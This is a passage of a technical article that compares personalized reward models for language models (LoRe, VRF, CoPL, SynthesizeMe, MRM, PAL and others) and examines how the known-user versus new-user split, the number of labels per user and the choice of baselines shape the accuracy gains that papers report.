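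The clearest practical advantage of encoders is speed. In the paper's measurements, computing a person's user part takes 0.6 milliseconds with VRF and 0.2 with VPL, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for three methods that run an optimizer, including LoRe. Processing a million people one after another would take at most 10 minutes with either encoder and 23 to 32 hours with the other three methods. These times exclude the language model's pass over the comparisons.

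When Dev adds a comparison, VRF can use the formulas in the second step to combine it with his stored distribution, without access to his older comparisons. Refitting a person's weights in LoRe requires keeping their older comparisons.

### Borrowing from similar people

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a new user's vector from the vectors of known users. It starts with a graph that links each known user to the responses that person chose or rejected. It then uses the graph to learn a vector for each user and response, so that multiplying a user's vector by a response's vector predicts how much the user likes the response. These vectors stay frozen when a new user arrives.

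Dev's neighbours are the known users who chose at least one of the same responses as he did. For each neighbour u, CoPL adds up the log-probabilities that u's vector gives to Dev's choices:

g_u = Σ log σ(s_u(y⁺) − s_u(y⁻))

where s_u(y) is the predicted liking of user u for response y. Dev's vector is an average of his neighbours' vectors, with weights proportional to e^(g_u/κ), where κ is a setting that controls how strongly the best matches dominate.

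Suppose Dev's neighbours are Ana and Ben, and he has supplied two comparisons. Ana's vector gives his choices probabilities of 88% and 73%, and Ben's gives them 27% and 62%. With κ = 1, the neighbours' weights are proportional to the products of these probabilities, 0.64 and 0.17, so Dev's vector is 79% Ana's and 21% Ben's. The reward model has eight alternative sets of adjustments to a language model, and Dev's vector determines which set is active in each layer.

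Choi and colleagues compared this procedure with two alternatives on a version of UF-P-4 with 10,000 simulated known users. Each of the 100 new users supplied 16 comparisons. Accuracy was 61.6% for the weighted average, 59.9% for an unweighted average of the neighbours, and 59.2% for a vector that an optimizer fitted to the new user's comparisons. Sixteen comparisons contain little information for fitting a whole vector, so this result doesn't show that borrowing from neighbours beats fitting in general. LoRe and MRM avoid this difficulty by fitting far fewer numbers.

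CoPL also needs people to rate the same responses. In this experiment, all comparisons for training and adaptation come from a fixed set of 25,993 pairs. With 16 comparisons per person, about six known users have rated each pair on average, so a newcomer quickly finds neighbours. In PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, a newcomer would have hardly any neighbours. CoPL couldn't calculate g_u for them, because the graph has no vectors for responses that no known user has rated.

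An average of known users' vectors also can't represent a taste outside their range. The experiment doesn't test this limit, because the 100 new users judge by the same four qualities as the known ones. The setup favours borrowing from known users, since the training data includes thousands of users whose tastes nearly match each new user's.

### Adding responses without labels

PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, supplements a new user's labelled comparisons with unlabelled responses. A language model can write any number of these, while every label takes some of the user's time. But an unlabelled response contains no information about whether the user likes it, so the method has to get this from the labels the user did supply or from other people.

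Choi and colleagues tried using a model to guess the missing labels for known users. Their graph model predicted held-out choices with 85% accuracy on UF-P-2 and 90% on UF-P-4. They then trained the reward model on its guesses for all users and pairs, which made the training set much larger. Compared with using only the real labels, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.8% on UF-P-2 and from 62.6% to 62.3% on UF-P-4. The drop is larger than the spread between runs on UF-P-2 and about equal to it on UF-P-4.

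Separate reward models for individual users, trained only on the guessed labels, did much worse, at 58.1% and 55.3%. This shows that extra responses can fail to improve a personal reward even when most of the guessed labels are right. It is not evidence against PerSPL, which deals with new users.

If the unlabelled responses include those in Dev's test comparisons, the model has already used the test responses, though not Dev's choices between them. This may be realistic, since a deployed reward model also has access to the candidate responses when it scores them. But other methods don't get this early access, so a fair comparison has to state which responses the model used.

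### Text as the user part

In the prompted version of *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, the language model stays frozen and is personalized through its prompt, which contains a persona and some of the user's past comparisons. The researchers expect 5 to 15 comparisons per user and split them into training and validation sets.

The language model first reads comparisons from the training part, with no information about the person, and says which response the person might prefer and why. The method discards every explanation that leads to the wrong choice. It repeats this ten times with random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps predict the choices in the validation part. The language model writes the persona from these explanations. The method then runs another ten trials, with the persona in the prompt, to select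 the past comparisons that are most useful as examples. The developer stores the persona and these examples.

The validation step is supposed to filter out false theories about the person, but it has so little data that a persona can pass and still describe the person badly. If three comparisons serve for validation, a set of explanations whose predictions are random has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. With ten such independent sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets all three right.

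The selected comparisons seem to matter more than the persona. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge on Chatbot Arena data, the comparisons alone raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%. Adding the persona left it at 62.0%, and the persona alone gave 53.7%, although the margins of error are about 4 points. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the persona alone gave 57.4% and the comparisons alone gave 55.1%, so which one helps more may depend on the model.

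When the user part is text, the person can read and correct it, and a developer can use it with another language model. The instruction for writing personas is also text in the prompt, but it belongs to the shared part because it is the same for everyone. The researchers optimized it on PRISM's training users and then reused it for Chatbot Arena.

### Stored and inferred user parts

Methods that adapt to newcomers in similar ways can still treat known users differently:

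| Method | Frozen for a new user | Computed from the adaptation set | Known user's part in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Base rewards | Weights, by optimization | Weights stored from training |
| MRM | Base rewards and w₀ | Weights, by a short step from w₀ | Computed in the same way |
| VPL | Encoder and reward model | Vector, by one pass | Computed in the same way |
| VRF | Encoder and base rewards | Weights, by one pass | Weights stored from training |
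| CoPL | Graph vectors and reward model | Vector, by averaging neighbours | Vector stored from training |
| SynthesizeMe (prompted) | Language model and instruction | Persona and selected comparisons | Computed in the same way |

When a method uses stored parts for known users, accuracy can drop from known to new users for several reasons. The shared part may not suit new users, or their inferred user parts may be worse than the stored ones. New users may also have supplied fewer comparisons. In the experiments with VRF, a known user's weights are based on 45 comparisons in PersonalLLM, and a new user's on 9. On Reddit TLDR, known users have 100 or 150 comparisons and new users have 50. On PRISM, the numbers are almost equal, at 9.1 for known users and 9.6 for new ones, which makes the accuracy gap easier to interpret.

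The difference between stored and inferred weights should matter less for LoRe. Joint training fits each known user's weights to that person's comparisons, so once training has fully converged, refitting them with the base rewards fixed would give an equally good fit. Known and new users would then differ only in how many comparisons they have and in whether they helped to shape the base rewards. This is not guaranteed for VRF and CoPL, because the stored part and the inferred part can come from different calculations.

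A researcher can isolate the effect on the shared part by deleting the stored user parts and inferring them again from k comparisons, using the same k for known and new users. Barreto and colleagues did the first half of this on UF-P-4, deleting the weights of the four known users and estimating new ones. Stored user parts are still the right choice for estimating how well a product will serve its existing users, who have longer histories than newcomers.

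### Keeping the test clean

The adaptation and test comparisons must be disjoint, which is harder to ensure when a method chooses between several candidates. SynthesizeMe, for example, has to pick one of ten sets of explanations, and picking the one with the best test score would use the test choices to build the persona. It instead validates the candidates on part of the person's adaptation set, so the test comparisons have no influence. This leaves fewer comparisons for writing the persona.

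The shared part must not learn from the adaptation sets. The fine-tuned baseline in the SynthesizeMe paper, a pooled Bradley–Terry model, doesn't meet this condition. Its training data included the adaptation sets and excluded only the test users' target comparisons. Its scores of 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM therefore come from a known-user test. The prompted judges had no such training, so it is unfair to attribute the whole difference in scores to fine-tuning as a technique.

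Step sizes and stopping points have to be chosen using other people's data. Suppose a researcher fits w to Dev's three choices by gradient descent, starting at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. After seven steps, w is 0.880 and the model predicts y. After eight, w is 0.896 and it predicts y'. If the researcher tries both and reports the better score, Dev's test choice has determined the number of steps. Choosing one setting this way for a thousand people inflates the score less than choosing a separate setting for each person, but it still inflates it.

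SynthesizeMe's benchmark reserves separate validation users for these decisions, 19 in Chatbot Arena and 65 in PRISM. The shared part of the model should not be trained on these users, because the best step size for users it was trained on may not suit a new user.

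## How much adaptation data to give, and whether the model uses it

A new-user score means little without k, the number of comparisons the model received from each user. A model that scores 65% with four comparisons per user would be useful to people in their first week with an assistant, but one that scores the same with 300 would be useful only to people willing to do hours of labelling. Even with k, the score doesn't show how the researcher chose the comparisons or whether their labels affected the predictions.

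### Budgets in published tests

The LoRe experiments use at most 50 comparisons per new user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) vary the number from 30 to 300 in *When Personalization Meets Reality*.

| Study | New users | k |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM participants | 3.87 on average |
| | PersonalLLM simulations | 9 |
| | Reddit TLDR workers | 50 |
| Dong and colleagues | PersonalLLM simulations | 30, 100 and 300 |
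| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated users, with prompted language models | 10 |
| | Left-out reward models | 50 |
| *Using Context Is Not Enough* | PersonalLLM simulations | 4 per prediction |

Adaptation budgets for PersonalLLM range from 4 to 300 comparisons per user, which would take a person between four minutes and five hours at a minute per comparison. For PRISM, new users supply more than twice as many comparisons in the VRF experiments as in the LoRe experiments.

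The "4 per prediction" in the last row understates how much labelling each user would have to do. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, the model reads four labelled comparisons before each prediction, but the researchers draw a fresh four from a pool of 100 for every test comparison. The 20 new users have 1,000 test comparisons between them, or 50 each if the numbers are equal. Fifty draws of four from a pool of 100 cover about 87 different comparisons, so a real person would have to label about that many to take this test.

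### Accuracy as k grows

A curve of accuracy against k is more informative than accuracy at a single k. To see how to read the curve, suppose 80% of people have one taste, 20% have the opposite taste, and everyone picks the response that fits their taste 70% of the time. A pooled model always predicts the majority taste, so it gets 70% of the majority's choices right and 30% of the minority's, or 62% overall.

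Compare it with two personalized models. The first goes by whichever taste fits more of the person's labels and tosses a coin if there is a tie. The second also knows that 80% of people have the majority taste, so it predicts the minority taste only if at least two more labels point that way than the other. Their accuracies, in percent, are:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Unlimited |
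|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Labels only | 50.0 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| Labels and population split | 62.0 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 70.0 |

Accuracy at k = 0, before the model has any labels from the user, shows how good its default is. Any difference between the two personalized models here comes from how well their defaults predict people's preferences in general. MRM learns its default weights w₀ in training. LoRe has no loss to minimize at k = 0, so its accuracy depends on the weights the optimizer happens to start from.

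The slope shows how much each additional label helps, and it usually falls as k grows. In the second row of the table, the first label adds 8 points, while the sixth through ninth together add 2.5. A steep slope is not always a good sign, because a model with a poor default has more room to improve.

The plateau is the accuracy the model would reach for a person with a long history. Here it is 70% because people depart from their own taste 30% of the time. A real curve can also flatten because the shared part of the model has no feature for some quality the person cares about, and more labels would not fix that. Simulated people who never contradict themselves help separate the two causes, because if the curve flattens well below 100% for them, the limit comes from the model.

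The pooled model has no user-specific component, so its accuracy curve is a horizontal line. The personalized model that uses only labels needs five labels per person to become and stay more accurate than the pooled model. The personalized model that is also given the population split needs two, and reaches 63.0% at k = 2. At k = 9 the two personalized models are only a point apart, so a paper that tests them only there would not show that, with one to four labels per person, the labels-only model is less accurate on average than the pooled one.

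These are averages, and a new user gets only one set of labels. At k = 5, the labels-only model identifies the right taste for 84% of people and correctly predicts 70% of their choices. For the other 16%, it infers the opposite taste and correctly predicts only 30% of their choices, which is much worse than guessing.

A fair curve uses the same people and test comparisons at every k. This is hard with PRISM, where some people have only two or three comparisons. If those people drop out as k increases, the curve partly reflects the change in who is left.

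### Two papers that disagree about the curves

Bose and colleagues vary k, the number of comparisons given from each new user, on PRISM, Reddit TLDR and PersonalLLM. They draw a different random subset of each new user's comparisons in each of 20 runs and average the results. LoRe's accuracy rises steadily with k on all three datasets. Accuracy stays nearly flat for VPL and PAL, although PAL's rises a little. They also found that the vectors representing new users in VPL and PAL hardly changed as comparisons were added.

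Cai and colleagues ran a similar experiment on PRISM and Reddit TLDR and reported quite different results. Every method improved steadily, including VPL, though LoRe made noticeable gains only once it had more examples. When data were scarce, VPL and GPO, which both take a person's comparisons as input, did better than methods that fit separate weights. Their own method, MRM, performed best at every k.

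The two teams also disagree about whether LoRe is worth using at PRISM's small budget. With all the adaptation data available from a new PRISM user, about four labels, LoRe is 10.0 points above the pooled baseline in the paper by Bose and colleagues and 1.1 points below it in the one by Cai and colleagues. Each team ran the other methods itself, on the same kind of split, and neither paper explains the gap. Neither paper alone is enough to support a break-even number for LoRe or the claim that VPL is insensitive to extra labels.

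MRM's rising curve is also a little puzzling, because Cai and colleagues take a single optimizer step per user, and the length of that step may be practically fixed. If so, more labels can't move the weights further from w₀, so the improvement must come from choosing the right direction more often.

SynthesizeMe is missing from their curves because the full set of examples did not fit into the language model's input. Methods that put comparisons into a prompt have a maximum number of comparisons, k, that they can use, and a person with a long history will have more than that.

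### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

Dong and colleagues study larger budgets. They treat eight of the reward models in PersonalLLM as known users and test how well several methods adapt to new simulated users. The reward models they train are based on Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. Accuracies are in percent:

| | k = 30 | k = 100 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 83 | 85 | 85 |
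| Non-personalized reward model | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Reward model of the most similar known user | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| Non-personalized model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Separate model trained on the user's full data | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a small transformer on many people's data to predict a choice from a handful of labelled examples. As in MRM, the training resembles the later task with a new user. GPO is 9 points above the non-personalized model at k = 30 and 11 points above it at k = 100, where the curve levels off. Its break-even point is therefore below 30, but the experiment can't show where, and the budgets of 4 and 9 in the LoRe experiments are also below 30.

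Fine-tuning makes the model worse at every amount of data tested, and the model is still 2 points worse with 300 comparisons. Using the reward model of the most similar known user instead makes almost no difference, which is less surprising with only eight known users to choose from.

The 85% in the last row is better treated as a reference point, though Dong and colleagues call it a theoretical upper bound. A method that also learns from other people can beat a separate model for each person. In the same paper, for known users with the most training data, a model that shares information between users scored 88%, while separate models scored 86%. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, so nothing in their choices prevents a score above 85%.

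### Which comparisons the person labels

Two adaptation sets of the same size can differ greatly in what they reveal about a person. Bose and colleagues use the simplest choice, a random sample of the person's comparisons. Random sampling makes the adaptation and test sets alike, whereas a deployed model has to learn from whatever the person rated first, perhaps while still trying out the assistant.

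*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests its method, PReF, with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The method learned each volunteer's taste from their first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it revised to suit the volunteer, who didn't know that anything had changed. Volunteers preferred the revised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

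That is encouraging for k = 15, especially since the shared part came from synthetic data. But the interval is wide. It extends 9.6 points either side of 67%, compared with about 4.5 if all 420 choices were independent, so the volunteers may well have differed in how much they benefited. The 67% is also a win rate against GPT-4o's original response, not a gain in accuracy over a pooled model. A revision towards the average person's taste might have won some of the same comparisons.

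A third option is to ask about the pairs that would reveal most. Suppose Dev is equally likely to have Ana's weights, (0.9, 0.1), or Ben's, (0.1, 0.9), and the model can show him one of three pairs. Here d is again the difference between two responses y and y' on the two base rewards:

| d | Chance of y with Ana's weights | Chance of y with Ben's weights | Uncertainty about the answer | Information about Dev |
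|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 73% | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0 bits |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| (2, −2) | 83% | 17% | 1.00 bit | 0.35 bits |

The last column is the information gain, which is how much Dev's answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about his weights. Only the third pair has any. One answer to it makes one set of weights 83% likely, whereas a hundred answers to the first two pairs would not change the model's estimate. The second pair shows why it is not enough to choose the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Its two responses are equally good on both base rewards, so Dev is equally likely to pick either one, whatever his weights are.

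*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method that chooses each question based on the answers so far. CAPE asks people how much they care about a criterion, such as humour or formal definitions, rather than asking them to compare responses. A statistical model, fitted beforehand to the complete preferences of many simulated users, captures which preferences go together. If someone doesn't want a conversational tone, for example, CAPE may ask about formal definitions next. It selects each question by information gain or by the uncertainty of the answer, whichever works better on validation data.

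The test covers medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems. Each simulated user cares about two to four criteria on average, and CAPE can ask five questions, chosen from about 15 criteria. GPT-4.1 then writes a response to fit the predicted preferences and grades how well responses match the true ones. Scores run from 0% for a generic response to 100% for one written with full knowledge of the user. Responses based on the population's average preferences score 72% to 82% before CAPE asks any questions, and asking five questions adds 4 to 6 points.

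Most of that improvement comes from knowing how preferences correlate, and choosing the questions well adds less. Five adaptive questions close 24% of the gap that the population average leaves, compared with 21% for five random ones, and it takes six random questions to match five adaptive ones. When Bose, Li and colleagues removed the correlations between preferences from the model, the score stayed close to the population average regardless of the number of questions.

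In this experiment, five chosen questions are about as useful as six random ones, but the ratio will be different elsewhere. In the example with Dev, the number of random questions needed to match the chosen ones has no upper limit if most available pairs resemble the first two. If one paper reports k = 5 with chosen comparisons and another reports k = 5 with random ones, the difference in accuracy reflects both the quality of the reward models and the quality of the questions. To compare the reward models, a researcher has to give both the same comparisons.

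Another reason CAPE's result doesn't carry over directly to the new-user test is that Bose, Li and colleagues divide their data by problem, not by user, so the test users may not be new. A simulated user can also answer any question, while PRISM participants rated only the responses they saw. A researcher who picks the most informative comparisons from a PRISM history is choosing among labels the person has already supplied, so using fewer of them doesn't reduce the amount of rating that person had to do.

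Dong and colleagues tried a method that searches a known user's history for the three comparisons whose prompts are most similar to the new one and shows them to the language model. Its accuracy was between 48% and 51% on all three of their datasets, no better than guessing. They suspect that a 7B model can't pick up subtle preferences from examples in its prompt.

### Reversing the labels

A model can have the right comparisons in its context and still not learn from the choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tests this with two small language models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), trained to score a response given four of the user's labelled comparisons. The researchers then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some or all of those comparisons and left every other word the same.

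The researchers kept only the swaps that should change the prediction. Because each simulated user follows a known rule, the researchers could list all the users whose choices would fit the altered labels. They kept an altered version only if at least one user fitted it and all such users would pick the other response in the test comparison. In UF-P-2, for instance, one user judges by helpfulness and the other by honesty. If the four labels fit the user who judges by honesty, reversing all four makes them fit the user who judges by helpfulness, and the correct prediction also reverses.

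They counted how often the model switched among predictions that were initially correct. A model that learned perfectly from the labels would switch every time. The average rate across both language models and three datasets was only 14.05%. With Qwen, it was 6.83% on UF-P-2 and 20.82% on UF-P-4.

The researchers' own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), switched in 77.81% of cases. Instead of leaving the comparisons in the prompt, P-TTT uses them to adjust some of the model's weights for each user. Every comparison pushes the weights towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one:

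new W = old W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that the model computes for the chosen and the rejected response (unrelated to the k that counts comparisons), v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. Reversing a label swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which gives an update of the same size in the opposite direction. The paper proves, for a simplified model with one such layer, that reversing all the labels exactly reverses their effect on the margin between two test responses.

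Reversing the user's labels still doesn't always switch the prediction. Suppose the unadjusted model prefers a response by 0.5. If the user's labels add 1.2, the margin is 1.7, and reversing them makes it −0.7, so the prediction changes. If the labels add only 0.3, the margins are 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction stays the same. P-TTT's high switching rate is therefore partly a consequence of its design, so accuracy on ordinary test comparisons is better evidence that it learns something useful. With Qwen, P-TTT scored 75.40% on UF-P-2, 64.00% on UF-P-4 and 61.27% on PersonalLLM. The version with comparisons in the prompt scored 53.33%, 60.46% and 51.05%.

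Training accuracy shows that the prompted models use the user's earlier comparisons. On UF-P-2, Qwen got 48.44% of the training comparisons right without them and 97.06% with them, while Llama got 49.55% and 99.81%. But the earlier comparisons hardly helped on new prompts, where Qwen's accuracy was the 53.33% given above and Llama's was 51.88%.

The researchers suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had previously been asked. The way they built the data makes this easy. Without context, a model can't do better than about 50% on UF-P-2, because the dataset's two users disagree about every pair. Adding four comparisons from the pool of 100 gives almost every training example a unique set of questions, since there are 3.9 million ways to choose four and only 7,516 training examples. A model can then memorize which response goes with each prompt and set of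 questions, without using the answers the user chose. What it memorizes this way doesn't help with a new prompt.

The result of the label-reversal test fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Training the model on the four earlier comparisons with their labels removed would be a more direct check. If training accuracy still came close to 97%, the model would not need the labels to reach it.

The researchers tried adding an instruction, in both training and testing, that explained what the labels meant and asked the model to infer the user's taste from them, but this didn't solve the problem. On UF-P-2, Qwen's switching rate rose slightly, from 6.83% to 8.98%, and its test accuracy from 53.33% to 53.97%. On UF-P-4, the switching rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17% and accuracy from 60.46% to 58.80%. Larger models may do better. Llama 3.3 70B did better with selected past comparisons in the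 SynthesizeMe experiments, but without a label-reversal test it is hard to say whether the labels were responsible.

Most of the users in these tests also appeared in training. *Using Context Is Not Enough* states in its appendix that UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 have the same simulated users in training and testing, with different test prompts, so both test only known users. For PersonalLLM, the researchers trained on 100 users and tested on those 100 plus 20 new ones, with 1,000 test comparisons from each group. They report only the combined accuracy, so P-TTT's 61.27% could mean that it did equally well on both groups, or that it scored about 72.5% on known users and 50% on new ones.

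## How the split changes the reported gain

When a paper scores known and new users separately, readers can compute a gain for each group.

A personalized reward model can beat a pooled baseline on users in its training data but do worse than the baseline on new users. In experiments by Bose and colleagues, PAL, which represents each user as a mix of prototype users, scores 70.8% on known PRISM users, 6.8 points above the pooled baseline's 64.0%. On new users, PAL scores 59.0%, 2.0 points below the baseline's 61.0%.

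### Two gains from each results table

The same subtraction for the paper's other results gives these gains, in percentage points, with known users before the slash and new users after it:

| | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | +0.6 / −2.8 | +6.8 / −2.0 | +7.0 / +10.0 |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | +0.1 / +0.1 | −1.3 / +0.1 | +8.0 / +6.9 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | +6.1 / −3.1 | −1.7 / −0.1 | +6.8 / +6.4 |
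| PersonalLLM, near uniform | −1.2 / −0.3 | −1.5 / −1.3 | +2.8 / +3.0 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 labels per known user | +3.6 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +4.9 | +5.0 / +6.2 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 labels per known user | +0.2 / −1.6 | +1.2 / −0.5 | +3.0 / +2.4 |

PAL scores almost as well as LoRe on known PRISM users but 12 points lower on new users.

The other large difference, for VPL on moderately diverse users, looks like an outlier. VPL's accuracy on known users is 86.4% in the most diverse population, 93.9% in the middle one and 92.0% in the most uniform one, whereas the pooled baseline, PAL and LoRe all improve steadily as users become more alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (the VRF paper) reports a separate run of VPL at the same moderate diversity setting, with accuracies of 87.3% on known users and 87.4% on new ones.

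On Reddit TLDR, the gains for known and new users are within 2 points of each other, but with 150 labels per known user, VPL's and PAL's gains still change sign between the two groups. The gains also shrink as the training data grow. With 150 labels instead of 100, the pooled baseline's accuracy on new users rises from 60.0% to 64.3%, while LoRe's rises only from 66.2% to 66.7%. This reduces LoRe's gain from 6.2 points to 2.4, so a gain can partly reflect a pooled model that had too little data.

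VPL and PAL have identical standard deviations in each of the nine PersonalLLM columns, which is unlikely for two different methods and may be a copying error. The means differ, so the gains above may still be right, but the printed standard deviations don't reliably show which differences between VPL and PAL are larger than noise.

### What an "overall" score hides

In the "overall" column of Bose and colleagues, PAL averages 64.9% on PRISM and the pooled baseline averages 62.5%. PAL appears to be 2.4 points better, although it is worse for half the people in the test. The paper describes VPL and PAL as often close to the pooled baseline on PersonalLLM and PRISM. This description fits their averages better than it fits PAL's separate results on PRISM.

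The average gives each group half the weight because the researchers put half the people in each group. A product may have a very different mix. If a share s of the comparisons comes from new users, PAL's gain on PRISM is

(1 − s) × 6.8 + s × (−2.0)

This is positive only if s is below 77%. According to these results, a new service would do better with the pooled model because it has almost no known users.

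An overall average can also hide a gain on known users. In the VRF experiments, PReF, another weighted-sum method, scores 87.7% overall on very diverse PersonalLLM users, 2.7 points below the pooled baseline. But it scores 4.1 points above the baseline on known users and 9.4 below on new ones. It would beat the baseline in a service where new users supply less than 30% of the comparisons.

The printed average is sometimes wrong. For Reddit TLDR with 100 labels, Cai and colleagues report that PAL scores 65.8% on known users and 65.9% on new users, but they give its overall score as 64.5%, which is lower than any average of the two could be.

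### Three sets of results on PRISM

Cai and colleagues reran LoRe, PAL and VPL on PRISM with nearly the same procedure. The VRF researchers ran the three methods too, over five random seeds. The results are very different:

| | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | VRF experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of pooled baseline, % | 64.0 / 61.0 | 64.3 / 64.2 | 60.0 / 60.2 |
| Gain of VPL | +0.6 / −2.8 | +0.3 / −0.2 | −0.4 / −1.4 |
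| Gain of PAL | +6.8 / −2.0 | −2.6 / −2.8 | +0.8 / +0.6 |
| Gain of LoRe | +7.0 / +10.0 | −1.3 / −1.1 | +0.4 / −0.5 |
| Gain of MRM | | +0.5 / +0.7 | |
| Gain of VRF | | | +2.1 / +1.4 |

In Cai and colleagues' results, every method's gain for known users is within half a point of its gain for new users. Personalization also makes little difference. GPO and the fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe stay within 0.3 points of the baseline, and only MRM, the team's own method, beats it by at least half a point in both groups.

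A second version of MRM gains 1.0 point on both known and new users, but it uses embeddings from a newer reward model than the pooled baseline does. Even without training on PRISM, the newer reward model scores 1.0 point higher on known users and 0.6 higher on new ones. Measuring this version's gain fairly would require a pooled baseline fitted to the same embeddings.

The paper's table doesn't support its claim that methods which take a person's comparisons as input show clear gains on Reddit TLDR, where people supply more labels. With 100 labels per known user, GPO gains 0.2 points in both groups, and VPL loses 0.2 and 0.1. LoRe gains slightly more, at 0.3 and 0.8, and MRM gains 0.9 and 1.2 with the same embeddings.

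Each team's method ranks first in that team's own table, which is common in machine learning and makes every ranking here less convincing. Bose and colleagues ran VPL and PAL with the original code and hyperparameters, except that they chose PAL's number of prototypes by cross-validation. The VRF team tuned other methods by their original protocols and searched a grid of 240 combinations of settings for its own method. A method may lose to the pooled baseline only because it was not tuned for the new dataset.

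### Looking for the cause of the conflict

Less tuning could explain why LoRe does worse when other teams run it. It seems less likely to explain all of the difference on PRISM, where Bose and colleagues report accuracy for LoRe that is 8.0 points higher on known users and 7.9 points higher on new users than Cai and colleagues report. Both teams start from frozen embeddings of Skywork-Reward, a public reward model, and score each user separately. Their pooled baselines are within 0.3 points on known users.

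The rerun's implementation of LoRe also seems unlikely to be faulty. Cai and colleagues tested a version of MRM that is close to LoRe in design, with each person's weights trained separately. It scores 63.1% in both groups, while LoRe scores 63.0% and 63.1%. Both results come from one team and probably share much of their code, so they don't rule out a problem with the data or the training. The number of base rewards is not a promising explanation either, because MRM's accuracy barely changes once it has more than two.

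The teams may have different amounts of data per person. Bose and colleagues have about four test comparisons for each PRISM user. If a model has a 65% chance of getting each comparison right, the lowest-scoring tenth of users will average only 21% by chance. Cai and colleagues report 37.9% for MRM on this group. At the same 65% accuracy, an average that high would require about ten comparisons per person, or more if some people are harder to predict. Cai and colleagues may have taken a comparison from every turn of a conversation, as the VRF team did to get about nine test comparisons per person.

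This makes the conflict more puzzling, because LoRe should have done better in the rerun if it had more labels per person there. Comparisons from later turns might be harder to predict, but then the pooled baseline should have done worse too.

Another clue is that the known and new users of Bose and colleagues seem to differ before any training. Without further training, Skywork-Reward scores 58.8% on known PRISM users and 57.3% on new ones. If users are assigned at random, this difference should average out to zero over many splits. With 20 independent splits and the printed standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.2, the standard error of the average difference is at most (1.1 + 1.2) / √20, or about 0.5 points, so a difference of 1.5 points would be surprising. The rerun has 59.5% for both groups, as expected.

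In the first paper, LoRe scores 71.0% on both groups of users, even though the new users are harder for every other model in the table. Its gain is 3 points larger for the new users, although one would expect it to do slightly worse on people who had no part in shaping its base rewards. Something other than chance may separate the two groups, such as a difference in how the researchers prepared their test comparisons.

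On Reddit TLDR, Skywork-Reward scores 56.3% and 57.3% for the two groups in one paper and 62.6% for both groups in the other. Neither team had trained anything before measuring these scores, so the difference must come from the choice of comparisons, the formatting of the text or the exact version of the model.

Results for LoRe on PersonalLLM conflict. It gains 6.9 points on new users in the most diverse population of Bose and colleagues and 5.0 in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, but loses 1.9 in the VRF experiments. LoRe's weighted sum can reproduce any pooled model by giving every user the same weights, so the loss must come from how the model was fitted.

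Two models of almost the same form, built on embeddings from the same reward model, score 71.0% and 63.1% on new PRISM users, and the difference is unexplained. The most direct check would be for each team to run its code on the other's prepared comparisons. This would show whether LoRe's accuracy depends on how the comparisons were prepared or on how the model was trained. Until the difference is explained, the 10-point gain is weak evidence that four labels from a new person are enough to personalize a reward model.

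### The comparator behind 1.7% and 36%

A method's advantage can also depend on the split because its competitor fails on one group. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, claim that their method is 1.7% more accurate than the previous best on known Reddit TLDR users and 36% more accurate on new ones. These are percentage points, and the competitor is P-DPO, a personalized version of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The paper also includes ordinary DPO, which has no user part and is the closest thing to a pooled baseline. Accuracies are in percent:

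| | Known users | New users | Difference from ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 | |
| P-DPO, one user part per person | 91.0 | 55.3 | +32.1 / 0.0 |
| P-DPO, five clusters of users | 91.1 | 54.6 | +32.2 / −0.8 |
| PAL, small version | 79.5 | 74.7 | +20.6 / +19.4 |
| PAL, large version | 92.8 | 91.6 | +33.9 / +36.3 |

The large version of PAL has about the same advantage over ordinary DPO for new users as for users seen in training. Its reported gain over P-DPO rises from 1.7 to 36 points because P-DPO loses almost all of its own advantage on new users. P-DPO scores nearly the same as ordinary DPO for them, as expected if it treats them all as one generic user. In that case, the comparison would be between a method with ten labels from each new user and one with none.

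Testing on new users instead of known ones can reverse a ranking. The small version of PAL scores almost 12 points below the better P-DPO model on known users, but more than 19 points above both P-DPO models on new users.

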